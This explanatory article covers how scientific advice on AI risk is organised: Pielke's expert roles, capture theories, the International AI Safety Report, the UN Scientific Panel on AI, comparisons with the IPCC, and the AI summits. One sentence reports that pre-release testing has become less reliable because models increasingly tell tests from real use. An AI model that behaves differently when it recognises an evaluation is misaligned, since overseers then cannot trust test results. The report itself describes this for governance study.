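# Dialogue between AI researchers, policy-makers and the public: how advice on AI risk is organised

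## What is science advice, and why is AI a hard case for it?

Science advice means providing scientific knowledge to people who make public decisions. The term also covers the institutions that arrange this, such as advisory committees, national academies and chief scientific advisers. Governments have long relied on science advice for medicines, food safety and climate change. In recent years they have also sought it on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as large language models.

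Suppose a minister must decide whether to make companies test such a model for dangerous abilities before they release it, but cannot judge the technical claims herself. The people who know the model best often work for the company that built it, which would bear the cost of the rule. University researchers and campaign groups can also advise her, but they have usually seen less of the model. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper on technology regulation, describes how policy-makers who recognise their own ignorance turn to those with expertise, who in AI are largely dominant technology companies with a stake in the answer.

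### The simple model and its critics

On the simplest view of science advice, scientists establish the facts and politicians act on them. In the extreme version, which Cash, Clark and colleagues described in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), researchers work behind a wall that keeps politics out, check one another's results through peer review, and deliver finished reports to decision-makers. Writers on the subject call this the linear model. The wall protects research from political pressure and leaves political choices to people with a mandate to make them.

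Cash and colleagues added people to the model one at a time to show where it fails. With one scientist and one decision-maker, the scientist may answer a question the decision-maker does not have, so the two need to talk before the research begins. If a second scientist gives conflicting advice, the decision-maker must choose whom to believe. Adding a second decision-maker leads to a dispute about fairness, because the two may disagree about who framed the problem and whose concerns counted. Peer review helps with the conflict between scientists but does little for the other two problems.

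Environmental policy supplied examples of both. Governments that had signed the biodiversity convention largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which addressed questions of little interest to them. The founders of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) took great care over peer review and vetting participants, but developing countries began to question the lack of their own scientists and perspectives in the process.

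Roger Pielke, an American scholar of science policy, rejected the linear model for the further reason that people want different things. According to *honest broker* (2009), a blog post on his work, he thinks scientists can help by keeping to their own field only in the rare cases where people share goals and causes have simple effects. The minister's case meets neither condition, because people disagree about how much innovation to give up for how much safety, and the path from a test result to harm is long and uncertain.

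### Four roles for an expert

If experts cannot simply hand over facts, they have to choose how to take part. Pielke (2007) distinguishes four roles they can choose from in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the closing chapter of *The Honest Broker*. He intends these as ideal types, which real behaviour only approximates.

A Pure Scientist takes no interest in the decision. In the book's opening chapter, Pielke's *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, a visitor asks a local where to eat dinner, and the local playing this role hands over the government's dietary guidelines. A Science Arbiter answers the decision-maker's factual questions. The minister might ask how often a model gave usable instructions for making a poison when researchers tested it. An Issue Advocate uses evidence to argue for one option, say a compulsory licence for large models. An Honest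 Broker sets out or widens the range of options and gives the likely consequences of each. Here the options might include licensing, legal liability, voluntary testing and no action. In a later newsletter series that reuses the chapter's title, Pielke compares this role to a travel website, which shows customers the available trips and lets them choose.

The four roles come from a two-by-two grid, in which one axis concerns the role of science in society and the other concerns democracy. A review in American Scientist explains the democracy axis through two views, which Pielke attributes to James Madison and the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. In the first, politics is a contest between interest groups, and scientists join it like any other advocates. In the second, experts owe decision-makers a clear account of the choices open to them.

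Pielke calls advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy, but he objects to a fifth figure, the Stealth Issue Advocate, who argues for a policy while claiming only to report the science. He also doubts that one person can be an honest broker on a contested question, because each expert has biases and few know everything relevant, so he recommends committees. However, a committee does not guarantee honest brokering. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Pielke accused the IPCC itself of stealth advocacy.

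Pielke's typology is better for describing the choice an expert makes than for classifying experts from outside. To call someone an honest broker, an observer needs to know which options the expert left out, and people often disagree about that. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, applied the typology to people who sent written comments on AI to US agencies. They inferred the roles from the sources that commenters cited, without data on which policies each comment supported, so the labels are an interpretation.

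### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Pielke's roles describe the adviser, while Cash and colleagues asked why decision-makers use some advice and ignore the rest. They proposed three tests. Credibility is whether the audience thinks the information is scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Salience is how relevant the information is to the decision the audience faces. It depends partly on timing, so a sound report has little salience if it arrives after the vote. Legitimacy is whether the audience sees the process as unbiased, fair and respectful of the values and interests of the people affected.

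Each audience makes all three judgements for itself, so a report can pass with one government and fail with another. Few officials can check the science themselves, so they judge credibility by who took part, which organisation backed the work, and whether the process looked like science or like bargaining. Cash and colleagues argued that each test has a threshold, and that doing well on two does not make up for failing the third.

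One of their cases concerned the shrinking aquifer under the US Great Plains. In south-west Nebraska, farmers and state managers chose the questions for a computer model of the groundwater, such as what a cap on pumping would do. Federal scientists built the model under peer review, and local technicians supplied well data. Several Texas water districts wanted to regulate pumping but lacked both close ties to such scientists and the information they needed to convince their constituents. The group restated its argument in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), which drew on more than 30 case studies, according to *Volcano alert level systems*, a later paper on hazard warnings. Comparing these cases supports the claim that all three qualities matter, but it does not show how much of each is enough. Cash and colleagues said in 2002 that they had found no formula for the balance.

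Science advice has to balance these tests because doing better on one can mean doing worse on another. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which first met in March 2026, is an example. It must report every year, so that its findings still describe current technology when governments receive them. The IPCC's assessment cycle takes six to seven years, and its counterpart for biodiversity takes three. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, made this comparison in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). He noted that the slower cycles leave time for extensive review of drafts, which helps the final reports withstand scientific scrutiny. The AI panel's speed makes its advice more salient but leaves less time for review. The panel can also issue shorter briefs between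 annual reports, and these receive even less scrutiny.

The negotiators faced a second trade-off, over control of the panel. Developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding it and wanted more say in nominating its experts, which would have made it more legitimate in their eyes. Richer countries opposed giving governments any way to influence the panel, arguing that it should be independent.

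### Persuasion, regulatory capture and information capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated or special group's own actions steer public rules towards its interests and away from the public interest, a definition that follows Carpenter and Moss (2014). Everyone who gives advice hopes to influence a decision, and a company that convinces a minister with good evidence has done nothing improper. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss thought that observers alleged capture far too easily. For them, a rule that benefits an industry is not enough to prove capture, since the benefit may be a by-product of a rule that serves the public well. They ask an accuser for three things: an account of the public interest that others could test and refute, a shift in policy away from it, and intentional action by the industry that plausibly caused much of the shift.

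A famous letter shows how hard it is to prove regulatory capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the new railway commission. He wrote that the commission would come to share the railways' views as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss pointed out that it contains only a prediction by an interested party, and no evidence of what the commission later did.

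Information capture is control over a regulator's decisions gained through the volume or technical complexity of the information supplied to it. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, developed the idea from US environmental rules. American agencies must consider every comment they receive on a proposed rule, and the law sets no limit on a comment's length. Each technical submission takes up the time of agency staff and every other participant. Groups with little money become exhausted and drop out, and the well-resourced side that remains, which can also threaten to sue, wins without convincing anyone.

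Wagner held that this can happen even to honest officials who are determined to resist, and even when nobody intends it. Carpenter and Moss require intent for regulatory capture, so accidentally overwhelming officials with documents would be information capture but not regulatory capture. Both differ from persuasion, in which an official weighs a case that others had a fair chance to answer.

Written comments on AI may not work in the way Wagner feared. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information. If firms were overwhelming agencies with technical sources, their comments should contain the most citations. But at equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Tran and colleagues found little support for the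 idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. However, trade associations usually speak for the same firms, and the researchers removed reports appended to comments, which is one place where excess material would appear. Companies can also make their case through lobbying, testimony and the press.

### What makes AI hard

Other industries also know more than their regulators, but the gap is wider in AI because so much of what researchers need to study is private. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, holds its training records and internal test results, and largely decides which outsiders may examine a model before release. A climate scientist at a public university can measure the same atmosphere as an oil company's scientist, but an AI researcher there cannot study an unreleased model unless its owner agrees.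 *Law Proofing the Future* lists this information imbalance, along with rapid innovation and concentrated resources, among the conditions that make capture more likely. Independent research does not fully close the gap, since industry also funds much of the field, and Oweke argues that this money favours commercial applications over work on AI's effects on society.

The speed of AI research makes it harder to rely on peer review as the usual sign of credibility. Tran and colleagues found that 41.9% of the research citations in their comments were to preprints, papers that researchers post before peer review. Of the 921 different preprints, 43.5% had later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and some of the rest were too recent to have done so. Officials who insisted on peer review would miss much of the current evidence, but if they accepted everything, they would have to judge its quality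 themselves. This is one form of the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on a risk before the evidence is firm and waiting until action may be too late.

Experts also disagree about how serious the risks are, and opponents of any conclusion can cite that disagreement. Cash and colleagues observed that parties who dislike an assessment's implications stress the uncertainty to damage its credibility. A minister who hears two eminent researchers contradict each other may follow the one whose policy she already preferred.

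Finally, one person often holds several of the roles that Pielke separates. An AI researcher may publish on the dangers of a model, draw a salary from its developer and campaign for a law. Four of the UN panel's forty experts hold their main post at large US technology firms. This is a conflict of interest, meaning a financial, professional or institutional tie that could bias an adviser's judgement, but a panel without such people would know less about how companies build and test their models. Insiders are valuable witnesses for the same reason, and the US Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings, the subject of *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), included a session titled "Insiders' Perspectives". Commenters outside the industry also often cite their own organisations' work. In the sample of Tran and colleagues, 55.8% of all commenters did so at least once, and businesses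 did not stand out from the others.

### The main channels

How much these difficulties matter depends on the advice channel, and above all on who selects the experts. The table shows the usual arrangement for each channel, though details vary by country.

| Channel | Who starts it | Who picks the experts | Is it open? | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment: appointed experts judge existing research for governments | Governments or an international body | Governments, the international body or an appointed chair | Closed drafting, public report | A synthesis of the evidence |
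| Summit | A host government | The host, through its invitations; each delegation chooses its own members | Mostly by invitation | Declarations and voluntary commitments |
| Hearing | A committee of the legislature | The committee | Usually public | Testimony on the record |
| Written consultation | A government department or agency | Nobody; contributors select themselves | Open to anyone who writes in | A file of comments for officials to weigh |
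| State institute, such as an AI safety institute, which tests advanced models and advises on their risks | A government | The institute, as employer | Mostly closed testing, some published results | Test results, methods and advice |
| Appointed expert group | A government, legislature or regulator | The body that appoints it | Varies; often closed meetings and a public report | Recommendations or draft rules |
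| Public deliberation, such as a citizens' assembly | A public body or civil society group | The organisers pick the expert speakers; a lottery picks the residents | Open only to selected residents, with a public report | Residents' recommendations |

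## How do the international scientific assessments of AI work?

Two international bodies write scientific assessments of AI for governments. The older one produces the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The other is the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. Neither body makes policy recommendations. Governments have less control over either text than over the reports of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel.

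### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley agreed to support a shared report on the science of AI safety. Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's 2024 notice about the project, *International AI Safety Report*. The government said that best practice at bodies such as the IPCC had inspired the report's guiding principles. Bengio's team finished an interim version in May 2024, a full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026, each in time for a summit. It also published shorter Key Updates between the two full editions.

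Governments chose some of the experts involved in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) could each nominate one person to its Expert Advisory Panel. The United States nominated an official from its Department of Commerce, China a researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Japan an expert from Sony. A separate team writes the report. Most of its members work at universities or non-profit institutes, and none of the writers of either edition lists a frontier developer as an employer.

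Companies take part at the review stage. For the second edition, outside specialists read early drafts, and then a combined draft went to the government nominees, a group of senior academics, civil society organisations and companies (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The writers used the comments they found appropriate. Fourteen companies reviewed the 2025 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Eighteen reviewed the 2026 edition, including OpenAI for the first time but no longer Zhipu. The acknowledgements name the companies but not the changes they asked for, so readers cannot tell from them how much company comments changed the text.

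Five of the civil society organisations that reviewed the 2026 edition, including the Carnegie Endowment and the Alan Turing Institute, each also employed one of its writers. This overlap is common in a small field, but it means that the draft had fewer independent readers than reviewing organisations.

As Chair, Bengio has the final say over the text. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures* gave the Chair of the first report ultimate responsibility and "final decision-making authority". Bengio wrote in 2025 that the British government had agreed to the writers' complete independence. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues say that the writing team jointly had full discretion over the content and that government nominees gave only technical feedback. A nominee who still disagrees after discussion can ask for a note of dissent,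 which the procedures allow the report to include, but no government can veto a passage.

Britain still has more influence over the project than other countries. It picked the Chair, and the Crown owns the copyright. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, the institute that Bengio founded in Montreal. The writers' independence therefore depends on a promise from one government, though none of this shows that a minister changed the text. In early 2025 the UK government said it would provide the secretariat only until the parties agreed on a long-term international home for the report.

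Work on the text of the first edition stopped on 5 December 2024. Before publication in January, OpenAI announced early test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than earlier models on hard tests of programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio used his authority as Chair to add a signed note at the front, warning readers that AI had gained capabilities since the report was written. If governments had needed to approve the text, he would probably have had to reopen talks with 30 of them or leave the news out.

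### Which governments backed each edition?

Thirty countries, including the United States and China, nominated advisers for the 2025 edition, and British and French ministers wrote a joint foreword. The 2026 edition has forewords from British and Indian ministers and names 29 of the same 30 countries as nominators, leaving out the United States. The list begins with the word "including", so it may be incomplete, and Bengio and colleagues do not explain the omission. Nominating an adviser is a weak form of backing, because both editions state that they do not necessarily represent the views of the supporting governments.

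The scope also narrowed between editions. The 2025 report had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the 2026 report dropped to concentrate on what it calls emerging risks, those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio explained in his foreword that the narrower scope helps the report complement other efforts, including the UN Panel. The new edition also drew on forecasts by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to give policy-makers more specific scenarios.

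A minister deciding whether to make companies test models before release would find relevant evidence in this edition but no recommendation. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how a firm plans to manage the risks of more capable models. Most such measures remain voluntary. They also warn that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish tests from real use. The minister might want to legislate because most measures are voluntary, yet doubt that a testing law would work because the tests are less reliable.

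### How governments negotiated the UN Panel

The UN Panel began with an advisory body that Secretary-General António Guterres convened in 2023. This body proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. The Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy from September 2024, committed governments to creating both. Negotiating the details took another eight months. Diplomats from Costa Rica and Spain led the talks, and their successive drafts show possible arrangements between governments and experts.

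The Digital Watch Observatory's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) describes a March 2025 draft that would have set up two committees. The Secretary-General would have appointed 20 experts to oversee everything the Panel published, and the General Assembly would have elected 40 advisers to contribute. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a larger role for the advisers, with an advisory council given the chance to review the annual report, to balance scientific independence with political legitimacy.

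In May the negotiators tried a different design, described on CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* page. A new assembly of governments, the Plenary on AI, would have met twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give it input. A committee of 20, half appointed by the Plenary and half by the Secretary-General, would have chosen the Panel's members. Of all the drafts, this one was the most like the IPCC, where a plenary of member states sets the rules.

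By June, the draft no longer included the Plenary or the committee. Under the new text, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General would recommend 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by Global Partners Digital, a group that campaigns for human rights in digital policy, called the new process more "state-centric" and asked for non-governmental groups to have a broader role in choosing members. The same article reported that the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, could not support the draft because the bloc wanted governments to have the leading role in AI governance.

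The outcome was closer to the position of the richer countries, which had opposed any government influence, according to former negotiator Tony Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations. The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), by consensus on 26 August 2025. It includes no step for governments to approve reports. Governments appoint the members, and up to twice a year they can question the co-chairs and give their views. The Group of 77 (2025) joined the consensus but told the Assembly that nobody should mistake its flexibility for a willingness to compromise on its priorities, which included a meaningful role in nominations and a "strong intergovernmental framework".

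Governments also could not agree on detailed working principles for the Panel, which the IPCC's members decide for themselves, so the resolution does not set out how the Panel should make decisions, review drafts or handle disagreement. Oweke noted that the Panel's own leaders must therefore both write and apply the rules. This gives the experts great freedom, but it leaves governments with no agreed procedure to point to if a finding angers someone at home.

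### Forty members and a contested vote

The resolution required the Secretary-General to choose members through an open call with published criteria, taking account of expertise, discipline, geography and gender. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff could not serve. The posts last three years and are unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. Over 2,600 people from more than 140 countries applied in about five weeks, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. Roughly one applicant in 65 got a place. The 19 women and 21 men chosen included experts from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Saint Kitts and Nevis, countries with no nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel.

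The General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members on 12 February 2026, in a recorded vote that the United States had insisted on. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the result as 117 in favour and 2 against, with 2 abstentions. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

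The two recorded objections came from the United States and Ukraine. The American representative opposed the Panel itself, calling it and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and said that the UN should not try to regulate technologies that would decide economic competition. The Panel has no power to regulate, so this objection concerns what its findings might lead to. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to one member, the Russian nominee, whom the Ukrainian representative linked to Russian institutions including a leading state-owned bank. The UN lists this expert as a managing director at Sberbank, responsible for "human-centric AI".

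Britain voted for the Panel. In the debate, its representative urged the new members to supply the missing rules by agreeing on, and then publishing, procedures for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion.

### Members who work for technology companies

Governments disagreed about their own influence over the Panel, but Oweke recalled wide agreement on protecting it from large technology companies. The June draft only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but the final resolution requires it. Candidates must declare financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated, and members must keep their declarations up to date. The resolution does not require the UN to publish the declarations, and it does not specify what happens when a member has a conflict, such as whether they must leave the room.

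Oweke doubted that the Panel could stay free of the industry's influence, because four of its members have their main posts at large US technology firms. He added that some of these firms have been accused of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research. According to the United Nations' *Panel Members* page, one of the four leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya that applies AI to social problems, one directs AI and healthcare research at Google DeepMind, one is a research director at Meta, and one is the chief scientist of Salesforce and also a professor at Stanford.

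The argument that insiders bring useful knowledge applies more to some of these four than to others. Only the Meta researcher's entry mentions work on keeping frontier models under control, and nobody on the Panel works for OpenAI or Anthropic. The Panel therefore appears to be influenced by industry but has gained little inside knowledge of two leading developers. In its FAQ, the UN gives the general answer that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose their interests, and that this helps keep their advice impartial. Outsiders would need to see the declarations to check whether this procedure works.

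A week after the preliminary report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden pointed out that it contained no declarations of individual members' interests (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*). The report named its donors, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gave no amounts or conditions. The researchers stressed that this was not evidence of capture. They compared this with the practice of other bodies: the European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's form in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC keeps its forms confidential but has a standing committee review them. The EU's expert panel on general-purpose AI must also publish its members' declarations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's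 *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

The critics disclosed ties of their own. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, and the outlet that published the article has received money from the Omidyar Network. Readers could weigh the criticism with these ties in mind because the article listed them, and the critics want the Panel's members to disclose their ties so that their readers can do the same.

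Company employees comment on a draft of the Safety Report and academics decide what to do with the comments, whereas on the UN Panel company employees are full members who help draft and review. This gives industry less direct control over the Safety Report, but Bengio and colleagues still depend on companies for much of what they know. For example, their statement that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in cyberattacks rests on security analyses by AI companies.

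### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Panel had little time to write its report, because the resolution ties the annual report to the Global Dialogue, and the first Dialogue was due in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected as its co-chairs Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The members first met in person in Madrid in April. Ressa told reporters at the launch, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, that they had written the report in about a month and a half and used data only up to May.

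The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers seven areas, from the technology's progress and its uses in health and farming to the economy, security, human rights, culture and child safety, and the management of AI. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. At the launch, Ressa also emphasised the concentration of power, reporting that the United States holds about 75% of the computing capacity in the world's largest AI clusters and China 15%. The United Nations (2026) announced that the first comprehensive report would follow in 2027.

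Neither governments nor the UN had to approve these findings. According to the UN's FAQ, the secretariat, which a UN office coordinates, does not direct the scientific work, and the findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The co-chairs did hear from governments on 19 June, when they met the General Assembly. Bengio recalled that delegates asked many questions about the gap between countries with advanced AI and those without it. The Panel released its report only 12 days later, so the meeting probably came too late to change much of it.

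It is less clear who settled the wording of the Panel's report than of the Safety Report. Ressa described the text as "the minimum we all agree on", yet Tucker and colleagues quoted its statement that "no member endorses every point". These can both be true if members accepted the whole but disliked parts of it. The Panel has two co-chairs and 40 members with equal standing, and Tucker and colleagues found no published method for settling disputes between them. They also could not tell why the report gave so much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and less to the harms of systems already in use. This emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members, and they argued that without knowing how the Panel chose its topics, readers cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects a judgement about importance or the Panel's membership.

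Journalists asked several times at the launch why a report with such an urgent message made no recommendations. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the work and damage the Panel's ability to supply evidence. An AFP reporter objected that the IPCC had spent decades explaining the science of climate change without prompting enough action. Bengio replied that the Global Dialogue exists to discuss policy, and that many scientists, himself included, take part in policy debates outside the Panel. People who had watched governments argue over the IPCC's summaries had advised the Panel to keep the evidence separate from the politics.

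### Comparison with the IPCC

According to Oweke, governments help to define the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policy-makers, while experts judge the evidence and write the reports. Tucker and colleagues write that governments approve each summary line by line, and consider this the IPCC's most serious problem of independence.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel on AI | IPCC |
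|---|---|---|---|
| Length of cycle | About one year between full editions | One year | Six to seven years |
| Who chooses the leaders | The British government chose the Chair | The 40 members elect co-chairs | Governments appoint them |
| Who sets the procedures | The British government published them | The Panel must write its own | A plenary of member states |
| Government control over the text | Nominees comment on a draft; no approval | Assembly hears the co-chairs; no approval | Governments review drafts and approve summaries line by line |
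| Independence | Writers have full discretion; a British state institute helps to run the secretariat | Findings need no UN approval; a UN office coordinates the secretariat | Experts judge the evidence, but governments can contest the summary's wording |
| Speed | Interim report six months after Bletchley | Preliminary report less than five months after appointment | Slow, with extensive review of drafts |

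Line-by-line approval takes time, and Oweke reported that it has become harder as climate change has become more political. But a government that has approved a summary cannot easily dismiss its findings afterwards. Governments do not approve either AI assessment this way, so a finance ministry that dislikes a passage in the Safety Report or the UN report can truthfully say that its government never agreed to it.

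The AI assessments probably could not have copied the IPCC, even if governments had wanted them to. A report that took six years would describe models no longer in use. If governments had to approve the summary, the United States, which voted against the Panel's appointment, would also have had a say in the wording. Ressa argued that a report without recommendations is usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila alike. She may be right about the form, but avoiding recommendations did not win American support for the Panel.

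As a compromise, the Panel could let governments comment publicly without giving them a veto. It could send a draft to all governments, publish their comments with its replies, and make the final decision itself. This would take up some weeks of an already tight annual cycle. It would also partly address the criticism from Tucker and colleagues, who asked the Panel to publish the evidence it receives and its answers to expert feedback.

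### Do two assessments duplicate or check each other?

The UN has overstated how new its Panel is. In a press release, it called the preliminary report the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and in its FAQ it contrasts the Panel with "one-off reports". By then Bengio's team had published an interim report and two full editions of the Safety Report. The Panel still differs from the Safety Report because it covers benefits as well as risks, including in fields such as farming and education, and because every UN member state had a vote on its membership.

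The narrower scope of the 2026 Safety Report has reduced the duplication. Governments now have to turn to the UN Panel for information on privacy or culture, while the Safety Report has whole sections on cyberattacks and biological weapons. Both still cover the progress of AI capabilities, the labour market, security and risk management. A second assessment of these subjects could be valuable, provided that the two groups examine the evidence separately.

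The Panel and the Safety Report are not fully separate. Besides Bengio, who heads both, four of the Panel's 40 members also contributed to the 2025 Safety Report. Hoda Heidari was one of its writers, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers, and Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee to its advisory panel. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the Panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee to the same advisory panel. Some overlap is hard to avoid because experts on AI risk are scarce, but the two bodies could have had different heads.

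The two reports also draw on the same research, much of it from AI companies. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the UN report warns against relying on developers' tests of their own systems, yet bases its claims about capabilities largely on evidence from developers and groups close to them. If a company publishes wrong test results, two teams that summarise them will repeat the error. An official who finds the same warning in both reports therefore has somewhat more reason to believe it than if it appeared in only one, but far less than if two unconnected groups had reached it from different data.

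Disagreement between the reports would be more informative than agreement. Thirty-five of the Panel's members did not contribute to the 2025 Safety Report, and they include a philosopher of technology, a physicist, a specialist in children's rights and several researchers who apply AI in African countries. If they disagreed with Bengio's Safety Report team on, say, how soon AI will displace workers, governments would learn that the answer depends on who judges the evidence. They are more likely to see such differences if the Panel publishes its members' disagreements, as Tucker and colleagues urged.

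### What have governments done with the reports?

Governments have passed the reports on, but evidence that they used them is harder to find. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page on the advisory panel says that its members will promote the findings in their own countries. In January 2025 the British technology secretary, Kyle (2025), sent the first edition to the House of Commons committee that oversees his department. His letter opened with the government's plan to use AI for economic growth, then turned to the report. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025) summarised the same edition on a public web page, *International AI safety report 2025*. Neither the letter nor the web page names a decision that the report changed.

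Stronger evidence would be a law, a regulator's impact assessment or a budget that cites a finding and differs from an earlier version because of it. Even then, ministers might have used the report to justify a choice they had already made. The Safety Report's influence is particularly hard to trace because it summarises studies that officials could also have read directly.

The UN Panel has a formal route to governments that the Safety Report lacks. Its members present each annual report at the Global Dialogue, which every UN member state can attend. After the 2027 session, the Dialogue's co-chairs will consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. Such a text would not be binding, but observers could compare it with the Panel's findings. Governments cannot edit the Panel's reports, but the resolution lets them decide, through the General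 Assembly, whether to continue the Panel's terms of reference when the Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact in 2027.

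## What have summits and cross-border meetings of scientists achieved?

Since 2023, governments have met researchers at a series of AI summits, and scientists have run smaller international meetings of their own. Organisers of such meetings often cite as precedents a 1975 conference on genetic engineering and the Pugwash meetings on nuclear weapons.

### Asilomar and Pugwash

In 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. About 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume. They agreed to match the strictness of laboratory containment to the estimated danger of each experiment, and to postpone the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health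 issued guidelines based on the same principle.

The conference clearly influenced those guidelines, since the NIH committee that drafted them first met the day after it ended. It is harder to show that Asilomar kept the public safe. No serious accident followed, but the NIH relaxed its rules within a few years as the experiments came to look less dangerous than Berg's group had feared, so there may have been little harm to prevent. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic modification of humans off the agenda, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. The precedent fits AI poorly in one respect, because the NIH could enforce its guidelines only where it funded the research, and frontier AI developers fund their own.

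The Pugwash conferences began in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash and brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. The conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with one of their founders, the physicist Joseph Rotblat. Supporters credit them with helping to bring about several arms control treaties, including the 1963 partial ban on nuclear tests.

The Pugwash conferences of scientists influenced the nuclear test ban talks, but one prominent idea from them did not produce the 1963 treaty. The United States wanted inspectors on Soviet soil to check that tremors were earthquakes and not underground tests, and the Soviet Union feared spying. At the 1962 Pugwash conference in London, American and Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic stations that would record tremors without inspectors present. Within months the idea had reached the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev,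 who offered President Kennedy three such stations that December. But the two sides still could not agree on the number of inspections, and the treaty left out underground tests, the only kind for which they needed the stations.

### The government summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The host of an AI summit chooses who attends and largely sets the agenda. For the first one, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government invited about 100 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. It invited China despite objections from some politicians in the governing party, and China sent a vice-minister of science and technology. More than 100 organisations, including trade unions and rights groups, complained in an open letter that the summit had shut out the people most affected by AI.

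The Bletchley Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but set no rules. The summit's most lasting results were the International AI Safety Report and the British and American safety institutes, which the two governments announced that week.

| Summit | Who took part | Part played by researchers | What participants signed | Place of risk on the agenda |
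|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | About 100 invited guests | Joined ministers and executives in round-table sessions | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | The main subject, with a focus on the most advanced models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders by video, ministers and companies in person | Supplied the interim Safety Report | Declaration by ten countries and the EU; voluntary commitments by 16 companies | One of three goals, with innovation and inclusion |
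| Paris, February 2025 | Over 1,000 people from about 100 countries | Held two days of scientific meetings beforehand; supplied the first full Safety Report | Statement by about 60 countries, including China but not the US or Britain | A minor subject beside investment, jobs and the environment |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Governments, companies and large public crowds | Held a research symposium; supplied the second Safety Report | Declaration by more than 80 countries and organisations, including the US, Britain and China | One of seven themes |

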